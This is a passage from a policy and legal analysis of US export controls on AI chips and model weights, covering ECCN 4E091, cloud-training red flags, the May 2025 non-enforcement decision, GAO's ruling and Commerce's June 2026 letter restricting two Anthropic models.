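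A pause would also have to cover the countries where the chips were, and the rule was of very little use for this. BIS set no ceiling on computing power inside the United States, and an American company that kept all its chips there needed no authorisation under the rule, whatever it trained on them.

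## Export controls on closed model weights, 2025 and 2026

A buyer that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model can still have one if it obtains the weights. To prevent this, BIS put the weights of advanced closed models under ECCN 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* described this as the first export restriction on model weights. The May 2025 decision not to enforce the rule left the entry without practical effect. In June 2026, the Commerce Department instead cut off foreigners' access to two American models by sending a letter to the company that had made them.

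### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry applied only to models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS counted operations used in later training, including fine-tuning (a shorter round that adapts a finished model to particular tasks), but not those used to collect and prepare data. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the first round and 2 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning would therefore have exceeded the threshold.

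BIS then excluded all published weights, however many operations had gone into them. It also excluded closed models that had taken fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore

$$T = \max(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}})$$

where $C_{\text{open}}$ is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. Developers could work this out for themselves or ask BIS for a ruling, and the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could give technical opinions. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold started there.

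A company that takes an open model and trains it further in private ends up with closed weights. BIS exempted such models if the extra training came to no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of $C_{\text{open}}$, whichever was higher. (The law firm Perkins Coie gives the fixed figure as 2.5 × 10²⁵, but BIS's own explanation gives 2 × 10²⁵.) The percentage would have mattered more as open models grew. With $C_{\text{open}}$ at 4 × 10²⁶, a company could have added 10²⁶ operations of private training, equal to the entry's original threshold, and the resulting model would still have been exempt.

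A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the entry to foreign developers. BIS treated the chips in a data centre as major components of a "plant" and the weights as the plant's product. If a company in Seoul trained a covered model on H100s, the weights fell under US jurisdiction wherever they went, and stayed there even after further training on uncontrolled chips. The rule would not have covered a model that a Chinese developer trained using only chips outside US jurisdiction.

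Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence. BIS's explanation describes a presumption of denial for every application in one passage and a presumption of approval for the partner countries in another. The regulatory text in AGORA's copy resolves most of this inconsistency by applying the presumption of denial only to recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the United States and its 18 partners.

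Companies from that group usually did not need to apply for a licence, because an exception let them receive covered weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries if they kept the weights in a facility that met the rule's standards for cybersecurity, buildings and staff. Eligibility depended more on where a company had its headquarters than on where it kept the weights. A German bank could have kept covered weights in Sarovia, the invented middle-tier country, while a Sarovian bank would have needed a licence to keep them in Germany, which BIS expected to refuse.

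The security standards included two aimed specifically at theft of weights. Companies had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that could reach the weights, and if someone could extract the whole model in six months or less, the interface had to be a narrow, reviewed one. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit works out at

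$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1.58 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s}} \approx 63{,}000\ \text{bytes per second}$$

That is around 10,000 words a second, which a service with many customers could easily exceed. Most commercial services would therefore have needed the narrow kind of interface.

### Training on rented chips

The chip caps did not stop a foreign company from renting computing power inside the United States. A Sarovian developer could rent 50,000 H100s in Virginia for two months and train a model using 10²⁶ operations without using any of Sarovia's allocation. But when the developer downloaded its own weights, it would be exporting an item under ECCN 4E091.

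BIS dealt with this by adding a "red flag" to its guidance for exporters, meaning a warning sign that a company must look into before going ahead with a transaction. It applied to any cloud provider that helped train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the partner group. BIS said that such help created a "substantial risk" of an export that needed a licence, and that if nobody obtained one, the provider would have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to do so.

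In practice, the flag could have worked like a presumption that training leads to an unlicensed export. It was formally weaker because BIS did not forbid the training, and a provider could clear the flag by establishing that the weights would stay in the United States.

BIS's explanation is also narrower than the guidance. It covers American providers that serve the US subsidiary of a foreign company, while the red flag in the guidance applies to any customer based outside the partner group. Cloud companies planning their compliance would probably have followed the guidance.

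The red flag, together with the training limits attached to the partner exception and the data-centre authorisations, would have reserved cloud training of frontier models for customers from 19 countries. Few customers rent chips on the scale this training requires, and providers could have recognised such orders from the number of chips and the length of the rental. A customer that split its training among several providers would have been harder to spot.

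BIS placed no new restrictions on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers while the weights stay with the developer. In the conditions for data centres, BIS also promised not to prohibit API access or the renting of chips to run finished models unless it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. A Sarovian hospital could therefore have used the best American model through an API, but could not have held a copy of its weights.

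### Why closed weights and not open ones

BIS gave several reasons for controlling model weights. A model without trained weights produces meaningless output, while outsiders can often find the rest of its design in public documents or work it out. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips for months, so an adversary cut off from chips would have to get weights from someone else. Anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a public service from helping with weapons. Weights can also be copied and sent anywhere instantly, so a terrorist organisation that obtained them once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

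Each of these steps also applies to open weights, and the last applies more strongly, since a terrorist can download an open model without stealing anything. BIS therefore needed a separate argument for not controlling open models. It judged that the best of them were weaker than the best closed models, because their developers had used less computing power and lacked some proprietary methods. It also judged that, "for now", the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. BIS said that small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, governments could examine the models, and small companies could build products, such as translation software, that the large developers had no expertise in.

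The exclusion for published models made sense as a policy against misuse, up to a point. Restricting a closed model achieves nothing if an adversary can already download a stronger one, and BIS made that argument when it tied the threshold to the best open model. But the exclusion applied to any published model, even one more capable than every closed model. A developer that BIS would not allow to sell its weights to one Sarovian bank could lawfully have posted them online for everyone, including China. BIS relied on the leading developers' commercial reasons for secrecy, and said that it would watch for heightened risks and consider how to respond. That was reasonable for companies that live by selling access to their models, but less so for a developer that publishes its models to win users or weaken a competitor.

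Someone who fears accidents would find the distinction between closed and published weights less satisfying, because nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to behave in ways its developer did not intend. BIS came closest to this concern when it listed the benefits of slow diffusion, including time to understand each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the weights spread, but it did not require anyone to use the time that way. It also quoted a presidential memorandum of October 2024, which warned that AI systems without sufficient protections could cause harm even without malicious intent.

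Because model weights were restricted and API access was not, users around the world could use frontier AI while a few companies in 19 countries kept the models. BIS described this as a way to spread the benefits safely. It also meant that users elsewhere would depend on suppliers that could be ordered to stop serving them.

### What happens when open models catch up

The control's value depended on how far open models trailed closed ones. Suppose that frontier developers multiply the operations used for their largest models by $g$ each year, and that open models match the frontier after $L$ months. If better algorithms are set aside, then

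$$\frac{C_{\text{open}}}{C_{\text{frontier}}} \approx g^{-L/12}$$

BIS said only that developers were increasing their scale by "several multiples each year". If $g = 4$, $C_{\text{open}}$ is a quarter of the frontier model's operations with a lag of a year, half with a lag of six months, and about 71% with a lag of three months. Once $C_{\text{open}}$ had passed 10²⁶, the entry would have covered only models above that rising level, and each would have ceased to be controlled after roughly $L$ months.

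*The Open Weight Paradox* calls this a ratchet, because each better open model exempts more closed models from licensing. BIS intended that effect, but it also gave foreign developers influence over an American control. If a Chinese company had published the strongest open model, American companies would no longer have needed licences for closed models up to that level.

The control would still have been of some use if open models lagged closed ones by only a few months. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders can use the months before an open equivalent appears to find and repair those flaws. The delay would help much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other countermeasures usually take longer. A short lag also weakens the case for a worldwide licence requirement, which would burden every exporter of covered weights even though open equivalents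 would appear within a year.

The adjustment also had a technical problem. BIS described it as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note to the entry compares training operations, which can give a different result. BIS itself said that closed developers get more capability from the same computing power. Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a closed developer with better methods used 2 × 10²⁶ to make a stronger one. If the operations "needed" to train the open model are those needed with its developer's methods, the stronger model is exempt. If they are those needed with the best methods anywhere, the stronger model is probably covered, but outsiders cannot calculate the threshold without knowing trade secrets. BIS accepted that training operations were only a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they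 appeared.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. A related model, Claude Mythos 5, had stronger cyber capabilities and a narrower set of users. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. A week before the release, the White House had issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and developers on new frontier models.

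On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before it exported or transferred the Mythos or Fable models to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quoted this requirement. Under the export regulations, foreign persons include anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and organisations incorporated abroad. The requirement also covered deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

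Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter. Press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gave a more specific trigger, saying that an American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users could then access the models' full cyber capabilities,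 including finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

Commerce withdrew the restriction in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. His letter also mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but gave no details (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick did not exempt Fable 5, although it was the model with the public safeguards.

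The second stage came 18 days after the first, when a letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Lutnick said in a public post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that the decision followed BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic confirmed receiving the notice, and wider access returned on 1 July.

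### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce relied on two legal powers. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used it before. The second, a regulation, lets BIS inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, and BIS normally sends it confidentially.

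Neither power clearly applies to someone who types a question into a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable's users receive answers to their prompts, but never its weights, architecture or code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies still relied on to support this view. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

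Commerce's best reply would be that the line between using a model and receiving it is less clear if enough of the model's answers can reproduce much of it. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories extract capabilities this way. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not count giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export.

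The essay credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with a different theory, that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology if someone needs them to develop a controlled item. Working exploit code might qualify in some cases. That theory would support controls on certain outputs, but Commerce had imposed its licence requirement on whole models and had not named the controlled items they could help produce.

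The letter's scope was also a problem. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but Commerce applied the requirement to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded Commerce's statutory authority.

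Commerce did not use ECCN 4E091. Harvard Law Review says this was because BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the May announcement only ended enforcement, and the entry was still in the regulations in June 2026. Using it would have meant reviving part of a rule that the administration had promised not to enforce. It also would not have done what Lutnick wanted, because BIS had limited the entry to weights and expressly left API access uncontrolled.

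### A published threshold or a letter to one company

The two methods differ most in how well a developer can plan for them. Developers decide how many operations to use before they start training, so under ECCN 4E091 they would have known from the beginning whether a model was likely to need a licence. The part of the threshold that could change was harder to forecast, but any change could only loosen the control. Anthropic had no such warning. According to the Miami Herald, it had tested Fable 5 with the government, obtained approval and released the model, and three days later it needed a licence to let a Canadian use it. Other companies could not tell from the letter which features of a model would lead to a similar letter for them. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS identify the technical characteristics that worried it and publish a temporary list entry based on them.

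Officials can write a letter much faster than a rule. BIS and other departments studied the weights control for about a year before BIS published it, while Lutnick's letter took effect within hours. If a jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's safeguards) really did give users access to dangerous hacking tools, waiting months for a rule would have made little sense. A threshold based on training operations could not have addressed such a problem, because a jailbreak does not change how many operations went into training the model. Commerce also undid the letter quickly, lifting it after 18 days, whereas BIS took 18 months to remove a rule it had stopped enforcing.

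But this speed meant skipping review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other departments had reviewed the action and that none had needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies had reviewed the AI Diffusion Rule. An emergency may justify acting before such a review, but it is harder to see why one could not have followed during the 18 days.

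The letter relied on more direct evidence of danger than the threshold did, but outsiders could not check it. A count of operations does not show whether a model can break into a power station or whether its safeguards work, while the reported jailbreak concerned both questions. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and the reported warning came from another company, not from a published test. The reason for the withdrawal was also unclear. Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented", which implies that something had changed, but he did not say whether Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, accepted new conditions or persuaded officials that they had overestimated the danger. A threshold is a crude measure of risk, but anyone can inspect and dispute the reasoning behind it.

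The letter was also an odd way to prevent the misuse it targeted. It left Anthropic free to serve every American, including any who wanted to use the jailbreak for crime, but cut off foreign engineers who were defending networks. Americans lost access only because Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone. Anthropic then promised to work with the government on standards and releases. On 26 June another American developer said it had shown officials what its new models could do and, at their request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. These arrangements may interest someone who fears accidents more than the letter does, because they are closer to oversight of the developer than anything in ECCN 4E091, though they were voluntary, unpublished and negotiated under pressure.

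Lutnick's letter was far harsher on allies than the rule. Under ECCN 4E091, a British or Japanese company could have stored covered weights without a licence if it met the security standards, its permanent staff could have worked with them whatever their nationality, and users in every country could have kept using the models through APIs. The letter applied the same restrictions to a British hospital, a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer. When Commerce relaxed them, American organisations were the first to regain access. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) told Lutnick that the action raised important questions for the wider American AI industry. One is commercial, since a foreign government or company choosing between a closed American model and a somewhat weaker open one now has to consider that Washington can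 cut off access to the closed model overnight, while nobody can withdraw open weights it already holds.

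## The May 2025 decision not to enforce the rule

BIS abandoned both the weights control and the chip caps on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Companies, European officials and research groups had spent the previous four months arguing about the rule. Most of the Americans among them, supporters and opponents alike, assumed that the United States should lead in AI but disagreed about whether limiting exports would help.

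### Objections from companies and from Europe

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, opposed the rule in the company's January statement. He said that officials had drafted its more than 200 pages "in secret" and without proper legislative review, and that it would give them control over how American companies design and sell computers and software worldwide. He also said that the rule covered technology already found in gaming PCs and would do nothing for security. The objection about gaming PCs was weak in practice because, even if the rule covered some gaming chips, its low-volume exception allowed each buyer in the middle tier far more of them than any gamer could use.

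Two trade groups also complained to President Biden, according to a Reuters report cited in Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). They were the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, and SEMI, which represents makers of chip-making tools.

Microsoft wanted to remove the rule's caps but keep its security standards for data centres and its restrictions on how customers could use them. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a post of 27 February 2025, the company's president, Brad Smith, asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to apply these standards and restrictions. He opposed the caps because customers in places such as Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates no longer felt sure they could buy the computing capacity they would need. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion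 on AI infrastructure that year, over half of it in the United States, and Smith argued that spending on this scale depended partly on selling services abroad.

Microsoft's position also suited its interests. A company of its size could meet the security standards more easily than a small competitor, while the caps limited how much it could build in any one middle-tier country. Smith could still be right about his customers' doubts, which he was well placed to hear.

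European officials objected mainly to the way the rule divided the European Union. On the day the Biden administration announced it, European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and should be able to buy chips without limits. They did not make the same case for the hundred or so middle-tier countries outside the EU. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that members who took up the matter in February complained that the tiers endangered the single market. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) describes a fear that the limits would derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

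Poland had particular reason to complain. Smith had recently been in Warsaw with Prime Minister Donald Tusk to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres when he wrote that Polish leaders were asking why their country had been put in the second tier. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, warned that second-tier countries might have to import the most advanced models, and that the restrictions would make it harder for leading companies to build data centres there.

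### Supporters who wanted a tighter rule

Anthropic, whose own models Commerce would restrict a year later, was the most prominent company to support the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April, it told BIS to keep and strengthen the rule. The company expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It thought the first country to build such systems would gain a decisive advantage.

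Anthropic asked for four main changes:

- Middle-tier countries with secure data centres and good technology controls should be able to move up a tier and obtain more chips.
- Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies.
- BIS should lower the limit of 1,700 H100s that a middle-tier buyer could order without a licence.
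- BIS should get more money for enforcement.

The first of these would have addressed the lack of any published way for a country like Poland to join the partner group. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) explained that the third was aimed at smugglers, who might place several orders just below the limit. Anthropic also urged BIS to leave the rule in force while revising it, because a pause would invite stockpiling. It cited Chinese companies' orders for 1.3 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, before the administration restricted that chip in April. Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s to China in all of 2024.

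Some of the filing's other evidence was much weaker. One of its smuggling cases involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. The filing priced 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or over $23,000 each, so the smuggled chips were almost certainly not comparable. In another case, a woman hid Intel processors for ordinary computers in a false pregnancy bump. A case in Singapore was more relevant. Prosecutors there alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, and Anthropic described the case as a scheme to send Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

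Anthropic also cited figures from the research group Epoch AI as evidence that the earlier export controls had worked. Since late 2021, the computing power used for training had grown about fivefold a year at American laboratories and about threefold a year at Chinese ones. But growth in China slowed about a year before the first chip controls took effect in October 2022, so those controls cannot have started the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it.

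An Nvidia spokesperson responded scornfully that China had half the world's AI researchers and that America could not "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Newsio, *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales*, 2025). Both companies had money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them.

Other supporters asked for conditions closer to what someone worried about dangerous models would want. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that licences should require customer checks for frontier-scale computing if the administration weakened other protections. MIRI wanted changes to the country allocations and to the way the control on model weights depended on open models. It also asked BIS to consider computing work other than initial training. MIRI published this response on 14 May, the day after BIS announced that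 it would not enforce the rule.

Anthropic warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks, which fit the misuse framing, but it wrote much more about the American lead over China. MIRI and Anthropic both supported controlling chips, but their goals were almost opposite. MIRI hoped for a coordinated pause and wanted to slow dangerous development everywhere, while Anthropic wanted China to slow down and the United States to speed up.

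### Commerce's reasons and the dangers it left out

BIS said in its press release that it was abandoning the rule because the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement rule and said the administration would pursue an "inclusive" strategy with trusted countries while denying AI technology to adversaries. The announcement came the same week as the administration's chip agreements with Gulf states.

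The complaint about downgrading was accurate for countries such as Poland and Brazil, but less accurate for the Gulf states, where buyers had already needed licences. BIS could cite the inventories, assessments and quarterly ceilings described earlier as evidence that the rule was burdensome, but it did not estimate their cost or explain how they would reduce innovation. It also did not consider Microsoft's proposal to drop the caps and keep the security standards.

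When the White House announced the original rule in January, it named most of the dangers in BIS's preamble, as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* (2025). The May press release mentioned adversaries but none of these dangers, though BIS named some of them in two of the guidance documents it issued the same day.

| Danger | January 2025 preamble | May 2025 guidance |
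|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Use by states and by non-experts | Use in arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
| Military and intelligence uses | Included | Included, with examples such as military planning, autonomous systems and electronic warfare |
| Offensive cyber operations | Included | Absent |
| Mass surveillance and other human rights abuses | Included | Absent |
| Loss of human control | Absent from the opening findings | Absent |

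BIS therefore still presented the danger as misuse, but now mostly by hostile states. It no longer mentioned the worry, raised in January, that a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. The reason may have been legal, since in May BIS was interpreting existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence and had no need to discuss other dangers. The omissions do not prove that officials had stopped caring about those dangers. When Commerce became alarmed about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models in 2026, it used the military-intelligence controls to act.

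The two administrations differed less over American predominance. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), the Biden administration said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and warned against moving the technology offshore. In May, BIS kept the first aim, calling it "global AI dominance", but did not mention the second. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, later asked the administration to restore the second in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They said the replacement rule should encourage companies to keep most of their infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States, and should impose strong security conditions on data centres abroad.

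### The three guidance documents

BIS presented the guidance as strengthening chip controls. The documents explained how BIS would apply existing prohibitions, but created no new licence requirements or caps. Many of those prohibitions depend on what a company knows, so the guidance made it harder for companies to claim ignorance.

**Huawei's chips.** The first document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerned three Chinese AI chips, the Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item under US jurisdiction while knowing that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. BIS applied it to Huawei in several steps:

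1. Chinese companies probably design these chips with American software, or have them made on equipment derived from American technology, so the foreign direct product rule brings the chips under US jurisdiction.
2. The designer then probably needed a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. If nobody obtained those licences, the chips are the product of a violation, and a company that uses them after this warning risks a violation of its own.

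The list was illustrative. BIS applied the same reasoning to any chip that met the 3A090 performance criteria and came from a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. It told prospective users to ask their suppliers for proof of the licences, and exempted only people who obtained a chip to test it. According to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, this was the first time BIS had presumed a "high probability" of a violation in a warning.

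**Training for customers from arms-embargoed countries.** In a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, BIS (2025) said that if the purpose was to train a model for a customer headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed (D:5) country, a licence might be needed to supply chips to a cloud provider, to transfer chips that a provider already had, or, for Americans, to give any kind of support. The requirement applied when a party knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

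This condition left a large gap. If a Chinese retailer rents 20,000 H100s from a data centre in Sarovia to train a shopping assistant, and nobody has reason to suspect another use, the policy statement does not require a licence. The January red flag applied whatever the model was for, so it would have covered a large Sarovian developer that the May statement did not.

BIS partly made up for the gap by warning that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence in these countries, even if they had broken no rule. A Sarovian cloud provider could therefore lose its supply of American chips for doing lawful business.

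The third document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gave exporters 11 new red flags for diversion. Some were obvious, such as a large order for delivery to a home address, or a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for the chips. Others were very broad. One applied to customers that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, and another to those that had received some but ordered many more afterwards. Together, these two covered nearly every company that had expanded its AI work since October 2022.

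BIS also recommended checks on customers' owners and lines of business, and visits or independent audits at data centres. It wanted extra scrutiny of sites able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Assuming each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 7,000 of them. Under the training assumptions used earlier, they would take about 14 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore covered sites much smaller than a frontier cluster.

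In this guidance, BIS also encouraged sellers to ask cloud providers to promise not to train any model for a customer from a D:5 country, although the policy statement restricted only some of that training. A cautious seller might therefore refuse lawful business. BIS had replaced limits that companies could calculate in advance with judgements about customers, which were more flexible but harder to predict.

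### Whether capped countries would have bought Chinese chips

Smith's most influential argument was that caps would send customers to China. He called the rule a gift to the Chinese AI sector and compared the danger with China's rise in 5G telecommunications. Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) quoted him as writing that Beijing was already telling countries that they "can't rely on the US". If he was right, the rule would have failed to achieve its own aims, because middle-tier countries would have built their AI on technology that Washington could neither monitor nor withdraw.

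For this to happen, Chinese chips had to be good enough and Huawei had to have enough of them to export. Anthropic's filing has performance figures relevant to the first condition. The TPP values below are calculated from its 16-bit figures.

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.78 |
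| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 12,480 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 2.08 |

The 910C reaches about 79% of the H100's peak arithmetic performance (TPP) but less than a third of the GB200's, and it needs twice as much electricity as the GB200 for the same work. A country with cheap power can tolerate these real disadvantages, and Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei could nominally match Nvidia's complete systems. Software was another obstacle, and DeepSeek had reportedly concluded that Chinese chips and software would need years to become a viable alternative.

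Supplying enough chips was probably the greater difficulty. Replacing one country's full allocation of 790 million TPP would have taken about 63,300 Ascend 910Cs, and replacing ten countries' allocations would have taken about 633,000. Neither Smith nor Anthropic estimated how many chips Huawei would make or export in 2025 or 2026, although the argument depends on those numbers. Anthropic reported that only 20% of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects, a share that had not improved since 2020. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, put China's total computing capacity at about a tenth of America's and its best chip four years behind.

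Huawei also had customers in China, where companies that had ordered 1.3 million H20s needed another supplier once the April restrictions applied. They would have needed fewer Ascends than that, because the H20 is weaker than the 910C, but Huawei would still have had to choose between them and foreign buyers. China might have accepted shortages at home to equip a few data centres abroad for political reasons. On these figures, it seems unlikely that Huawei could have replaced US chips across the whole middle tier by 2027.

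Smith's argument is stronger over a longer period. Anthropic cited a projection that China would invest $76 billion in its chip supply chain over 2025 and 2026, more than any other country. A government planning its infrastructure for the 2030s had reason to doubt an American supplier whose allocations ended in 2027, and might have preferred to start learning to use Chinese systems early, even if they were worse. The caps could have helped Huawei find customers years before it had the chips to supply them.

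The Huawei guidance made this alternative riskier. A Malaysian company that turned to Ascend chips because it could not get enough H100s could have faced penalties, including loss of access to American products. BIS issued the guidance on the same day it removed the caps that might have pushed buyers towards Huawei.

### Whether a press release could suspend the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the May 2025 decision not to enforce it. BIS posted two versions of its press release, one saying that Commerce had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The department later explained that it had only begun the process of writing a new regulation.

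On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and Congress can then use a special procedure to disapprove it. BIS had not sent them the press release.

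GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. It agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was unfinished and so not yet open to review. But it found that the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule met the legal definition of a rule, because the order came from an agency, applied to every regulated company, governed future conduct and changed policy.

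The Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures, unless they substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO found that the order had such an effect because it suspended licence requirements, reports and licence exceptions for everyone. Suspending the exceptions also took away permissions that the rule would have given exporters.

In its reply of 30 January 2026, Commerce argued that the press release was not a final action. It relied on a test from *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 appeals court case, under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO responded that the test determines when private parties can sue, not when Congress may review a rule. It added that the order was final anyway, since Commerce had identified no further step that would confirm or change it.

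Commerce also said it was merely telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, which GAO had treated as a matter of internal procedure. GAO said the cases differed because the Justice Department had changed how it used its prosecutors while the law continued to operate, but Commerce was acting as though its rule no longer existed. GAO found a closer parallel in a credit union regulator that had used a press statement to end a duty to report overdraft fee income.

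Commerce had a reasonable point, since exporters had the same obligations on paper before and after the announcement, and GAO itself said that the rule was still in effect. GAO based its answer on what happened in practice. Commerce had supported GAO's position by telling it that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the order was an internal matter.

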